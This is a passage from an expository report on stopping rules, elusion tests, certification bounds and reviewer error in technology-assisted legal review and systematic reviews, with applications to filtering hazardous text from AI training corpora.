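Suppose the team uses samples of 300 documents and wants to be 95% confident that elusion is below 1%. If elusion is exactly 1%, a sample has a 4.9% chance of containing no relevant documents and passing, so a single test is sound. But if elusion stays at 1%, the team has a 22% chance of passing at least one of five tests and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Elusion would normally fall between tests as reviewers found more relevant documents. Even if it fell evenly from 1.4% at the first test to 1% at the fifth, the team would have a 14% chance of passing while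 elusion was still at least 1%.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn against a further mistake, which is to use a failed sample to improve the search and then count the same sample as evidence for the improved version. The team has already seen where that sample's missed documents were. Their simplest remedy is to test each new version on a fresh sample, which prevents the search from being fitted to the test. The figures above already assume a fresh sample every time, so a team that intends to continue until it passes also has to limit its total risk of error before it starts. If it allows five tests with a 1% risk in each, the total risk is at most 5%, and each sample needs about 460 documents instead of 300. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also mention confidence sequences, which are intervals designed to remain valid however often someone looks at them.

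### Fixing the stopping point in advance

Lewis and colleagues avoid sequential bias by choosing the stopping point before the review begins. Their quantile binomial confidence bound rule starts with a random sample that contains $r$ relevant documents. Separate reviewers label this sample so that it doesn't influence the main review. The main review team stops when it reaches the $j$-th of those $r$ documents, with $j$ calculated in advance.

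To calculate $j$, suppose the review continued until it had found every relevant document. At some point it would have reached the recall target $t$. A relevant document chosen at random has a probability of about $t$ of being found by that point, so the number of sampled documents found by then follows a binomial distribution with $r$ trials and success probability $t$.

The team stops too early only if $j$ or more of the sampled documents come before the target point. To have confidence $1 - \alpha$ that this won't happen, it chooses the smallest $j$ for which

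$$\sum_{i=j}^{r}\binom{r}{i}\,t^{i}\,(1-t)^{r-i} \le \alpha$$

This calculation doesn't depend on how the classifier ranks documents or on whether lawyers add documents from keyword searches during the review. The team can therefore use the rule with commercial software whose selection method it can't change.

Lewis and colleagues give the following values for a recall of at least 80% with 95% confidence. The last column is the expected number of documents a team must read to find the sample when 1% of the collection is relevant.

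| Relevant documents in sample ($r$) | Stop at ($j$) | Share of sample found | 95% confident that recall is no higher than | Documents read to find the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | 100% | 1,400 |
| 30 | 28 | 93% | 98.8% | 3,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 89.8% | 15,800 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 86.0% | 45,700 |

The guarantee of 80% is the same in every row. With a larger sample, the team needs a smaller safety margin and can stop closer to the target. With a sample of 30, a team using the naive check would stop at the 24th relevant document, four sooner than the rule allows.

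A slightly larger sample can be worse than a smaller one, because $j$ has to be a whole number. With any sample of 14 to 21 relevant documents, the team has to find all of them. A team with 21 will therefore probably have to read further than a team with 14, despite the extra work of sampling seven more relevant documents. One sampled document can remain unfound when the sample reaches 22, and two when it reaches 30.

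When the team must find the whole sample, the formula becomes much simpler. The review stops too early only if all $r$ documents come before the target point, which has probability $t^r$. The requirement is $t^r \le \alpha$, so for 95% confidence

$$r \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln t}$$

This gives 9 relevant documents for a recall of 70%, 14 for 80%, 29 for 90% and 59 for 95%, and higher targets require many more.

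Lewis and colleagues point out that the same method can set a cutoff in a ranking that a classifier has already produced, which is closer to what a developer does. The developer would read random documents from the training corpus until it had found, say, 30 target documents. It would then rank those 30 from highest to lowest classifier score and remove every document in the corpus that scored at least as high as the 28th. With 95% confidence, the filter would remove at least 80% of the target documents. If one document in 10,000 were a target, finding those 30 would mean reading about 300,000 documents.

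### The ten-document target rule

Cormack and Grossman had earlier proposed a rule of this type with a fixed sample size. The team draws random documents until it has found ten relevant ones, hides them from the review, and stops when the review has found all ten. Cormack and Grossman calculated that this gives a recall of at least 70% with 95% confidence.

Lewis and colleagues examined several certification rules used or proposed for one-phase reviews and found only this one valid. It is slightly better than Cormack and Grossman claimed. Nine documents are enough for a recall of 70%, and ten support just over 74%. The difference comes from an approximation in the original calculation that is accurate only when the target is close to 100%. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam extended that calculation to other targets, and their formula gives 30 documents for a recall of 90%, while the exact formula gives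 29.

The rule's main weakness is that the stopping point depends entirely on the last of the ten documents to be found. If one of the ten is an irrelevant document wrongly labeled as relevant, the classifier may rank it near the bottom of the collection, and the team then has to read almost everything to reach it. The rule that stops at 135 of 158 can tolerate such a mistake because it allows 23 of the sampled documents to remain unfound. A relevant document that looks nothing like the others can create just as much work, but then the rule is working as intended, since there may be more documents like it.

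### When a larger sample saves work

Finding 10 or 14 relevant documents takes far less work than finding 158, and Cormack and Grossman recommended keeping the sample small. Lewis and colleagues argue that a small sample usually raises the total cost of the review, because it often makes the team continue far beyond its target. Relevant documents become sparse towards the end of a review, so each extra percentage point of recall takes more reading than the last. They add that a party required to hand over 80% of its relevant documents to an opponent may not want to hand over 90%.

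They tested this on nine categories of news articles, chosen to cover three levels of prevalence and three of difficulty. For each category, they simulated a single review of about 161,000 articles in batches of 200. They drew 100 random samples of each size and recorded where the rule would have stopped the review, with a recall target of 80% and a confidence level of 95%. They measured the total work as the number of documents read in both the sample and the review.

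In one category that was common but difficult to classify, the worst sample of 14 relevant documents led to a review of 152,324 documents, nearly the whole collection. The worst-case total was lowest with a sample of 129 relevant documents. About 3% of the articles in this category were relevant, so finding 129 would mean reading roughly 4,300 documents. In another category, the worst case with 14 relevant documents required reading 14 times as many documents as the worst case with 30. For two of the nine categories, a larger sample reduced the median number of documents read as well as the worst case.

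The category for news about Algeria was an exception. Its articles were so easy to classify that the review reached every relevant one after 6,400 documents, so stopping late could never add much reading. Only 0.24% of the articles were relevant, and finding each one for the sample meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones. A sample of 30 would have taken more than 12,000 documents, nearly twice as many as the review itself. Larger samples are therefore worthwhile when the end of the review takes a lot of reading, but not when relevant documents are rare and easy to recognise. Hazardous text is probably rare, but a developer can't assume that it is easy to recognise.

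### Predicting what remains

The cost of random samples has led researchers to look for ways to estimate recall from documents the team has already read. Yang and colleagues propose a method called Quant, which uses the classifier's predictions. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability that document $i$ is relevant, then

$$\text{estimated recall} = \frac{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{read}} p_i}{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{all}} p_i}$$

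The team knows how many relevant documents it has read, but Yang and colleagues got better results by using predicted probabilities in both sums. If the classifier's predictions are all too high or all too low, the errors partly cancel. QuantCI, a more cautious version, stops the review only when the recall estimate minus two standard deviations reaches the target.

Both versions assume that the probabilities are well calibrated, so that about 30% of documents with a score of 0.3 are relevant. But in the simulations, the scores of unread documents were too low when a category was hard to classify. The formula then underestimated how many relevant documents remained, and reviews stopped early.

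QuantCI compared best with the knee rule at low recall targets. At a target of 30%, reviews using QuantCI required on average 3 times the minimum possible reading, compared with 6 times under the knee rule. If a review stopped early, these figures include the further reading needed to reach the target. At 70%, the two methods required about the same amount of reading. At 90%, QuantCI required 3.4 times the minimum and the knee rule 2.4 times. Lawyers rarely want a recall of 30%, so they would seldom benefit from QuantCI's largest advantage.

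Stevenson and Bin-Hezam fit a declining curve to the rate at which relevant documents appear in the part of the ranking already read, then extend it to the rest. Their model, a counting process, treats the number of relevant documents still to come as random, with an average equal to the area under the extended curve. The team stops when it has found enough relevant documents to meet the target even if the number remaining is near the high end of the prediction.

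*A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam and Stevenson, 2025) describes GRLStop, which learns from past reviews when to stop. It divides a ranking into 100 batches. After each batch, a neural network receives the share of relevant documents in every batch read so far, a classifier's estimates for the unread batches, and the recall target. The network then chooses whether to stop or continue. In training, its total reward is highest if it stops at the batch where the review reaches the target, and falls the further it stops before or after that batch.

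The table compares the two methods at a target of 90% recall. The medical collections, from an evaluation campaign called CLEF, each contain about 30 systematic reviews. The governor's emails are 290,099 messages from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida, searched for 34 topics. The Enron collection has 685,592 documents but only two topics. The figures for the counting process are for the authors' preferred curve.

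| Collection | Counting process: mean recall | Topics that reached 90% | Share read | GRLStop: mean recall | Topics that reached 90% | Share read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 2017 | 96% | 90% | 15% | 94% | 77% | 7% |
| Medical, 2018 | 94% | 83% | 14% | 87% | 70% | 7% |
| Medical, 2019 | 98% | 97% | 21% | 84% | 70% | 6% |
| Governor's emails | 100% | 100% | 4% | 95% | 94% | 1% |
| Enron | 85% | 50% | 4% | 91% | 50% | 5% |

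GRLStop required much less reading on the medical reviews and the governor's emails, and its mean recall was often near the target. But between 23% and 30% of the medical reviews fell short of 90% recall. A party to a lawsuit has to defend a single review, and a good average over other reviews doesn't show that this one reached the target. When trained to favour recall over less reading, GRLStop met the target on both Enron topics and required reading no more than 20% of the collection, though two topics are too few to conclude much from.

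The counting process also depends heavily on the quality of the ranking. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam applied it to 29 rankings of varying quality that other research groups had produced for the 2017 medical reviews. With the same curve as in the table, mean recall fell to 70%, and only 35% of reviews reached the 90% target. A more cautious power-law curve raised those figures to 92% and 84%, but required reading 69% of the documents. Failures usually occurred when a long stretch of irrelevant documents was followed by a few more relevant ones, which a curve fitted to the early part of the ranking can't predict. A developer should expect the same problem if some hazardous documents are unlike the rest.

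The method has a confidence setting, but it doesn't work like the confidence level of a certification rule. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam say users should not interpret it as the probability of reaching the target. When they lowered it from 80% to 20% on the 2017 reviews, the share of reviews that reached a 90% target fell only from 90% to 87%.

In the same experiments, the certification rules were more reliable than the counting process but often required far more reading, sometimes of the entire collection. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam attribute this to an assumption that relevant documents are equally likely to appear anywhere in the ranking, but the derivation by Lewis and colleagues assumes only that the sample is a random selection of the relevant documents. The extra reading is better understood as a result of providing a guarantee that holds even when the ranking is poor.

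### Stopping without a recall target

Some recent stopping rules don't use a recall target. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) assigns a cost to reading a document and a payoff to finding a relevant one, and recommends stopping when further reading is no longer worth its cost. With the costs and payoffs chosen for its tests on patent searches and systematic reviews, its rules generally achieved a higher net benefit than rules based on recall. The methods in Fletcher and Stevenson's *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) stop a review when the documents already read contain enough information to make a decision. On reviews of medical diagnostic tests, they greatly reduced the reading, and in most cases the conclusion was consistent with all the available evidence.

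Such a rule works for a medical question because later studies often repeat what earlier ones found, so missing some of them does little harm. Repetition makes hazardous text harder to remove. If five documents contain the same dangerous procedure and a developer finds four, a model can still learn the procedure from the fifth.

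## How far can the relevance judgements behind a recall figure be trusted?

Recall estimates and certification rules both depend on someone reading each sampled document and deciding correctly whether it is relevant. Reviewers often disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier decisions. A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, so it leaves out reviewers' mistakes however large the sample is.

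### How often reviewers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement by overlap, also called the Jaccard index. This is the number of documents both reviewers marked relevant, divided by the number at least one marked relevant. If two reviewers each mark 100 documents relevant and 67 of those are the same, their overlap is 67/133, or about 50%.

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, summarise two earlier studies. In the first, published in 2000, Ellen Voorhees compared the judgements of three professional assessors on 49 search topics from TREC. The overlap between each pair of assessors was 42% to 49%. In the second, Herbert Roitblat and two colleagues used documents that Verizon had given the US Department of Justice when acquiring the telephone company MCI. Two teams of professional reviewers independently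 read a random sample of 5,000 documents. The overlap between the teams was 28%, and each team's overlap with the original production was only about 16%.

A senior attorney then settled the 1,487 documents on which the two teams disagreed. The teams' decisions had a recall of 77% and 84% when measured against the resulting judgements, but 49% and 53% when measured against the original production. The first standard favours the teams because it treats every decision they agreed on as correct, but the original production is not known to be correct either.

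Voorhees concluded that 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper limit, because that was how well humans agreed with each other. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, therefore warn that a 70% recall estimate based on an independent reviewer's judgements doesn't mean the search missed 30% of the relevant documents. Some of the apparent misses will be the reviewer's own mistakes.

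Even a single expert is inconsistent. In *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, Cormack and Grossman (2017) studied Roger Christman, a senior archivist who had sorted 401,960 emails from the administration of Virginia governor Tim Kaine. At least two years later, he reread a sample of 2,798 without seeing his earlier decisions. Two months after that, he reread the 901 on which his first two decisions differed.

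The estimated overlap between the reviewer's first two rounds was 81% for emails that the state had to preserve because of the Virginia Tech shooting, 60% for archival records and 64% for restricted records. Measured against his final decisions, his original review had a recall of 97%, 89% and 98% respectively. These results are good, but they measure his consistency, so a mistake that he made twice counts as correct. He called the last round "a challenging review", which suggests that many of the disagreements involved difficult documents rather than slips.

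Cormack and Grossman also simulated reviews with the judgements that Voorhees had studied. On average, the software showed the simulated reviewer 94% of the relevant documents, but the reviewer missed enough of them that end-to-end recall was 55%. Reading the whole collection would have raised recall only to 57%, so the reviewer's judgement limited recall much more than the search did.

### Why rarity magnifies mistakes

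A validator, the person who labels the sample, can overlook a relevant document or mark an irrelevant one as relevant. In an elusion test, the second mistake usually matters more because nearly every document in the sample is irrelevant and could be mislabelled this way.

Suppose that true elusion is 0.05% and a team samples 100,000 documents from the null set, 50 of which are relevant. If validators recognise all 50 but wrongly mark 0.5% of the irrelevant documents as relevant, they report about 550 misses, of which about 500 are false. Estimated elusion is then 0.55%, eleven times the true rate. For a review that found 8,000 relevant documents and left 900,000 unread, recall would appear to be 62% when it was really 95%.

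If the validators instead overlook 20% of the relevant documents and make no other mistakes, they report 40 misses when there are 50, and recall appears to be 96% instead of 95%. The direct method samples the whole collection, so its estimate is unaffected if validators overlook the same share of found and missed documents, because both numbers shrink in proportion.

The TREC Legal Track of 2009 shows that an error rate of 0.5% is realistic. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron for documents that met mock legal requests. For each request, law students or professional reviewers labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents. The teams could appeal against these labels to a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority, who made the final decision.

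Grossman and Cormack used the final labels to compare five technology-assisted reviews with the students' and professionals' decisions. The table gives their rounded results. The prevalence and false positive rates are calculated from the published recall, precision and number of documents produced.

| Request | Manual reviewers | Prevalence | TAR: recall, precision | Manual: recall, precision | Irrelevant documents marked relevant by manual reviewers |
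|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | Law students | 0.3% | 78%, 91% | 76%, 5% | 4.4% |
| Accounting rule FAS 140 | Law students | 1.4% | 67%, 88% | 80%, 27% | 3.1% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 0.3% | 87%, 69% | 25%, 13% | 0.5% |
| Destruction of documents | Professionals | 0.4% | 76%, 84% | 37%, 26% | 0.4% |
| Football and gambling | Professionals | 3.3% | 76%, 91% | 79%, 89% | 0.3% |

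The professionals wrongly marked 0.3% to 0.5% of irrelevant documents as relevant on all three of their requests, but their precision ranged from 13% to 89%. Much of that difference comes from how many documents were relevant to each request. About 28,000 documents met the football request, easily outnumbering the false positives, while only about 2,200 met the request for financial forecasts.

The technology-assisted reviews averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, compared with 59% and 32% for manual review. Only the difference in precision was statistically significant. The comparison also favours the software because Grossman and Cormack chose the most consistently successful of that year's technology-assisted reviews, four of them by a team Cormack led. The five in the table averaged 80% on F1, a measure that combines recall and precision, while 15 of the 24 reviews submitted scored 43%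 or less.

Label errors also distorted the official recall figures. For four requests, the estimated recall of the best submissions rose from below 20% in the draft results to about 80% after the appeals. Webber and others attributed the change to biased assessors. Cormack and Grossman reply that ordinary mistakes explain it equally well, since the sample represented more than 700,000 irrelevant documents and the assessors only had to mark several thousand of them as relevant. They consider a false positive rate far below 1% typical, which is closer to the professionals' results in the table than to the law students'.

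### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows how often its validators make each mistake, it can correct the estimate. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of relevant documents that validators mark relevant. Specificity, $Sp$, is the share of irrelevant documents that they mark irrelevant. When true elusion is $p$, the share of the sample that they mark relevant will on average be

$$q = Se \times p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

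Solving for $p$ gives the correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

If the validators in the example make both kinds of mistake, with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, they mark about 540 documents relevant, so $q$ is 0.54%. The formula gives 0.0004/0.795, or 0.05%, which is correct.

This calculation is sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate because it subtracts that rate, 0.50%, from an observed rate of 0.54%. If the team believed the false positive rate was 0.4%, it would estimate elusion at 0.18%, more than three times the true rate. If it believed the rate was 0.6%, the estimate would be −0.08%. When 10% of documents are relevant, the same two errors hardly matter, giving estimates of 10.1% and 9.9%.

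Measuring the false positive rate accurately enough is impractical. To know it to within 0.02 percentage points, the team would have to test its validators on roughly 480,000 documents already known to be irrelevant, and the elusion estimate would still be uncertain by half its value. In a sample of 1,500 documents, the validators would mark about eight relevant on average, nearly all of them wrongly. Even if the team knew both error rates exactly, sampling error would make the corrected estimate negative about 44% of the time.

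A statistical method called latent class analysis can estimate reviewers' error rates without a set of known answers. It compares several reviewers' decisions on the same documents and finds the error rates and share of relevant documents that best explain their pattern of agreement. But it assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently of each other, both on relevant documents and on irrelevant ones. Difficult documents violate this assumption because they tend to mislead every reviewer.

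### Validators who know too much

The correction also assumes that validators make mistakes at the same rate in the sample as in the test of their accuracy. This may not be true if they know that the sample comes from the null set, because they then expect every document to be irrelevant, and their own team may have to reopen the review if they find otherwise. In the running example, validators who overlooked half the relevant documents in an elusion sample would on average report a recall of 89% instead of 80%.

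Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, argue that if validators know or can guess the earlier decisions, there is no limit on how wrong the recall estimate may be. They compare such validators to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people who knew the answers. It is less clear how large the effect is in ordinary reviews, since the independent reviewer in the Irish comparison didn't usually find more relevant documents in the elusion samples.

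The proportion of relevant documents in a set may also affect how reviewers judge them. Grossman and Cormack suggest that reviewers miss more of the relevant documents when these are scarce, because of fatigue and boredom. Other studies have found that assessors become less willing to mark documents relevant when many of those they see are relevant. Error rates measured at one proportion may therefore be wrong for another.

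Changing the instructions during a review can cause errors even if every reviewer follows them carefully. Suppose lawyers decide halfway through that a request also covers draft contracts. Reviewers have already rejected some drafts under the old rule, and the classifier has learned from those decisions. Unless the team reviews the rejected documents again, those drafts will stay out of the production. Forrest, writing for ACEDS, adds that similar errors can arise when reviewers apply unchanged instructions to a new batch of documents that differs from earlier ones, or when new reviewers replace old ones. Recall has a clear meaning only if the team applies the final definition to every sampled document, including those labelled earlier.

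A team can also overestimate recall by using the same reviewers to train and validate the classifier. If the reviewers wrongly think a certain type of document is irrelevant, the classifier learns to exclude it, and the reviewers then judge those exclusions to be correct. Cormack and Grossman therefore want errors in the training labels to be independent of errors in the evaluation labels. Independent errors usually make recall look too low rather than too high.

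### Disputes over marginal documents

Lawyers sometimes attribute disagreement about relevance to the many documents that are borderline. Relevance in litigation is broad. Oard, Baron and colleagues (2010) explain in *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* that a whole document is relevant if one fragment of it bears on a contested issue. A reviewer who skims a long attachment can easily miss such a fragment.

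Grossman and Cormack examined 211 documents that professional reviewers had rejected in the 2009 exercise, but that both a technology-assisted team and the Topic Authority considered relevant, to find out how many of the errors were borderline. They judged that 65% were plain errors, such as rejecting an email that asked a colleague to pay $80 for fantasy football. They attributed another 31% to misreading the instructions, as with automatic warnings about full mailboxes, which the Topic Authority counted as relevant to the destruction of documents because they told people to delete messages. In their judgement, only 4% were open to reasonable dispute.

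Grossman and Cormack's classifications are good evidence that professional reviewers overlook obviously relevant documents, but probably understate how many disputes are reasonable. The pair classified the documents themselves, covered only two of the seven requests, and examined only documents that the Topic Authority had accepted as relevant.

A few disputed documents can change a recall estimate substantially. If the earlier elusion sample of 1,500 contained three clearly relevant documents and two disputed ones, estimated recall would be 82% with the disputed documents counted as not relevant and 73% with them counted as relevant. A team can report both figures to show the parties how much the dispute affects the estimate.

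Discussion doesn't always produce agreement. Grossman and Cormack recount an experiment from the 1950s in which two groups judged the same 15,000 documents against 98 requests. After the groups had considered each other's choices, they still agreed on only 31% of the documents that either thought relevant. In the US case *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, the parties met several times to discuss coding disputes, then sent the few they couldn't resolve to Grossman, whom the court had appointed as special master.

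### Blind samples, second readings and adjudication

To guard against validator bias, teams usually validate a blind sample, which mixes documents from every group in random order and hides both their origin and the earlier decisions. In the stratified example with 3,000 documents, about 15% of the sample was relevant, compared with 0.2% of the unread documents. Validators see enough relevant documents to stay alert, and they have no reason to expect any particular document to be irrelevant. Courts have ordered this kind of blind validation.

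Blinding removes one source of bias but doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. To reduce those, a team can have two people label every document and a third settle the disagreements. Grossman and Cormack estimate that the majority vote of three experts might reach 75% recall and 75% precision against an independent standard, compared with 65% for one expert. If the first two people disagree on 5% of a 3,000-document sample, the team needs 3,150 more readings than it would with one person labelling each document.

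Rechecking only the documents marked relevant takes much less work. In the sample of 100,000, the first validator marks 540 documents as relevant, but only 40 of them are. A second reader who had the same error rates and made mistakes independently would wrongly accept only two or three of the 500 irrelevant documents. But the second reader would also reject about 8 of the 40 relevant ones, and nobody would recheck the 10 that the first validator overlooked. The team would report about 35 misses instead of the true 50. This is much closer than 540, but it makes recall look too high rather than too low. In practice, the second reader would probably do worse, because documents that misled the first are likely to be confusing.

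To recover overlooked documents, Cormack and Grossman tested having a second reviewer decide whenever the software and the first reviewer disagreed. In simulations based on Voorhees's data, this raised average recall from 55% to 64% and required only about 750 extra readings per topic. The method is sensible for improving a review, but using it to validate one is risky. If the classifier under test helps determine which labels are rechecked, labels that count against it may be overturned, while mistakes it shares with the validator remain. Critics of the 2009 exercise similarly complained that the Topic Authority had advised the teams and did not judge appeals blind. A validation team should choose documents for rechecking without consulting the classifier, and the adjudicator should not know who made each earlier decision.

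### Language models as reviewers

A language model can label far more documents than a team of lawyers, so it might make large validation samples affordable. Redgrave LLP tested one in the June 2026 study that supplied the earlier example of a misleading elusion test. The documents came from a public archive on the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. To count as relevant, a document had to contain evidence about compliance with legal obligations; mentioning opioids or sales was not enough.

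Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports on two reviews of the same 45,004 documents. Relativity aiR for Review, a generative AI tool, found 88% of the relevant documents, while a 24-person team using active learning found 64%. This is a large advantage on a difficult task, but it comes from one collection and one definition of relevance. The tool's recall was well above the 65% that Voorhees considered a practical limit for independent human reviewers. This may be partly because the tool's instructions conveyed the expert's interpretation unusually well.

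High recall is also not enough for validation. In the sample of 100,000, a model with 88% recall would find 44 of the 50 relevant documents. If it also wrongly marked 0.5% of the irrelevant documents as relevant, it would report 500 false misses, as many as the human validators did.

The two recall figures don't show whether the tool and the human team missed the same documents. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 4% of the relevant documents (12% of 36%). If the team missed everything the tool missed, the figure would be 12%. Independence can't be assumed, since a badly scanned page or an unfamiliar code word could cause both a language model and a simpler classifier to miss a document. The risk of shared errors is greater if a developer uses the same language model to label a filter's training data and to validate the filter.

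Such a validation could be almost worthless if the validator shares the filter's errors. Suppose a filter removed 8,000 target documents and left 2,000 in the corpus. If the validator recognised only 10% of those 2,000 because it tended to miss the same documents as the filter, estimated recall would be about 98% when true recall was 80%. To check for this, the developer could have human experts label a random sample without seeing the validator's decisions, then compare the validator's error rates on documents the filter removed and on those it left. When target documents are rare, the sample would have to be very large to include enough of those the filter missed.

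The certification rule described earlier would have a developer read about 300,000 random documents to find 30 target documents. A labeller that wrongly marked 0.5% of harmless documents as targets would add about 1,500 false positives to those 30. If the false positives scored like ordinary text, the rule would set the cutoff so low that the filter removed most of the corpus. An expert could recheck all 1,530 in about two weeks at 20 documents an hour, but would not see any targets the labeller had missed. If the missed documents were unlike the ones the labeller recognised, the guarantee would cover only the kinds of hazardous document it could identify.

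## How do systematic reviews deal with the studies they may have missed?

A systematic review is an attempt to gather every study on a question, such as whether a drug works or how accurate a blood test is. Many reviews then combine the results statistically in a meta-analysis. Missing studies can bias the answer, especially if hard-to-find studies tend to have different results from the others.

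Reviewers first search bibliographic databases, which may return thousands of records, each usually a title and an abstract. They then read these records to decide which studies deserve a closer look, a step called screening.

Searching and screening each have their own recall. Suppose that 100 relevant studies exist, the search returns 80 of them, and the reviewers recognise 76 of those 80. Search recall is 80%, screening recall is 95%, and overall recall is only 76%. Because the search never returned 20 of the studies, the team cannot learn anything about them even by carefully sampling the records it left unread.

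Reviewers have no list of every study conducted. A developer is better placed because it holds the entire training corpus and can sample any part of it.

### Testing whether screening can stop

Many screening tools rank the records by predicted relevance, as in a one-phase legal review, so the team again has to decide when to stop. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) proposes a statistical test for this. The team interrupts the ranked screening and reads records drawn at random from the rest. It then calculates how likely it would be to find so few relevant records if it had missed its recall target. When that probability falls below 5%, the team rejects the hypothesis that it has missed the target and stops screening.

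Let $a$ be the number of relevant records found before sampling began, $k$ the number found in the sample, and $t$ the recall target. If recall is still below the target, the number of relevant records that were unread when sampling began must have been at least

$$K = \left\lfloor \frac{a+k}{t} - a + 1 \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If $N$ records were unread at that point and the team has since sampled $n$ of them, the number of relevant records in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. The probability of finding $k$ or fewer is

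$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

A larger number of unread relevant records would make such a result even less likely, so the team only has to test the smallest number, $K$.

For example, suppose a team has screened 4,000 of its 10,000 records, found 190 relevant ones, and is aiming for 95% recall. If 10 relevant records remained, recall would be exactly 190/200, or 95%, so the team has to rule out 11 or more. If it draws records from the other 6,000 and finds nothing relevant, it can stop after about 1,430. If it finds one relevant record, $K$ rises to 12 and the team has to read a little over 2,000.

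The test takes much more work when there are few relevant records. One of the test datasets, a computer science review, had only 47 among 5,999 records. When the simulated team reached 95% recall, it had found 45 and had 5,029 records left to read. To rule out three or more relevant records among those, it would have needed to read a random sample of nearly 3,200 and find none relevant. Two relevant records remained, so a sample of that size would probably have included at least one, and the team would have had to continue. In a review of proton beam therapy with 240 relevant records, the team would have had to rule out 13 or more among the remaining 3,369, which would take a sample of about 690 if none were relevant.

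Callaghan and Müller-Hansen also tested a version that needs no random sample. It treats the most recently screened records as if the team had drawn them at random. It tries every possible starting point for this set and uses the one that gives the lowest $p$. The ranking is supposed to put relevant records first, so the records already screened should contain at least as many relevant ones as a random sample would. If so, the test is conservative.

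The simulations used 21 datasets from completed reviews, with 100 runs on each dataset. The datasets had between 284 and 8,911 records each. The target was 95% recall with 95% confidence. The table compares the two versions of the test with two common alternatives.

| Stopping rule | Runs that missed the target | Records left unread |
|---|---|---|
| Test on a random sample | 3.29% | 15% on average |
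| Test on ranked records | 0.95% | 17% on average |
| Stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row | 39% | 41% on average |
| Estimate the total from an initial random sample | 39.67% | most often none |

The average saving of 17% therefore comes from the version without random sampling. It is modest partly because seven of the datasets had fewer than 1,000 records, and partly because Callaghan and Müller-Hansen used a simple classifier that they hadn't tuned to the data. A poor ranking reduces the saving, but with true random sampling it doesn't make the test less reliable.

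### Is the test a certification rule?

Lewis and colleagues found every earlier certification rule invalid except the ten-document target rule, but it is unclear whether they meant to include this test. They mention the test among rules that change how a team selects documents, but they don't analyse it with the rules they reject. They even suggest that its way of handling the unknown number of relevant documents might help reduce the sample their own rule needs.

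One of their criticisms does apply, because Callaghan and Müller-Hansen repeated the test after every record and, as they acknowledge, did not formally correct for the sequential bias this can cause. In six simulated scenarios, the random-sample version stopped too early about 5% of the time, as intended, but the rate can be higher. In the worked example, if 12 relevant records remained instead of 11, the team would stop below its target about 7% of the time. This would do little harm, since recall would still be at least 94%.

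The version without random sampling is harder to justify as a certification rule. Yang and colleagues class it as a heuristic because it assumes, rather than ensures, that the ranked records are a random sample. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024) count it as a certification rule in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*. Yang and colleagues have the better argument, because if a classifier overlooks a group of unusual studies, the last few hundred records it selected may contain fewer relevant ones than the unread records do, and the test will then be too optimistic.

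The closest thing to a reply is an evaluation that Müller-Hansen co-wrote, *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026). It compared 15 stopping methods in 223 simulated runs on 81 datasets. The hypergeometric test, applied to ranked records, was the only method that never stopped before reaching its recall target. Stopping after a series of consecutive irrelevant records gave a mean recall of about 35%. The rule by Lewis and colleagues missed an 80% target in 1% of runs, well within the 5% it allows, and never missed a higher target.

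The hypergeometric test required extra reading to achieve this reliability. After reaching a target of 95%, the simulated teams read an average of 34% of the remaining records. The results are good evidence that the test works on ordinary systematic reviews, but they don't prove that it will work with every ranking. Repke and colleagues also left out datasets in which fewer than 1% of records were relevant, and hazardous text is probably rarer than that.

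The handbook of Cochrane, a leading publisher of medical reviews, does not recommend stopping screening early, according to *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024). Some reviewers do it anyway without explaining how they decided. A 2025 survey, *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, identified 96 reviews in which software had excluded records automatically, and 57 of them did not state a stopping rule.

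A review that screens every record can still miss more relevant studies than one that stops screening early. Callaghan and colleagues point out that reviewers who have to screen everything may narrow their search to keep the work manageable, and nobody measures how much recall this loses. If a narrow search finds 70% of the relevant studies, the review's recall is at most 70%, even with perfect screening. If a broad search finds 90% and screening stops after identifying 95% of those, the review's recall is 85.5%.

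### Checking the search

Reviewers can't sample the studies their search missed, so the usual way to test a search is to check whether it finds studies they already know to be relevant. They collect a benchmark set of such studies, perhaps from earlier reviews or from experts, and calculate the share that the search returns, called relative recall. In *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*, Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed published reviews and protocols and found that reviewers rarely carry out or report such checks.

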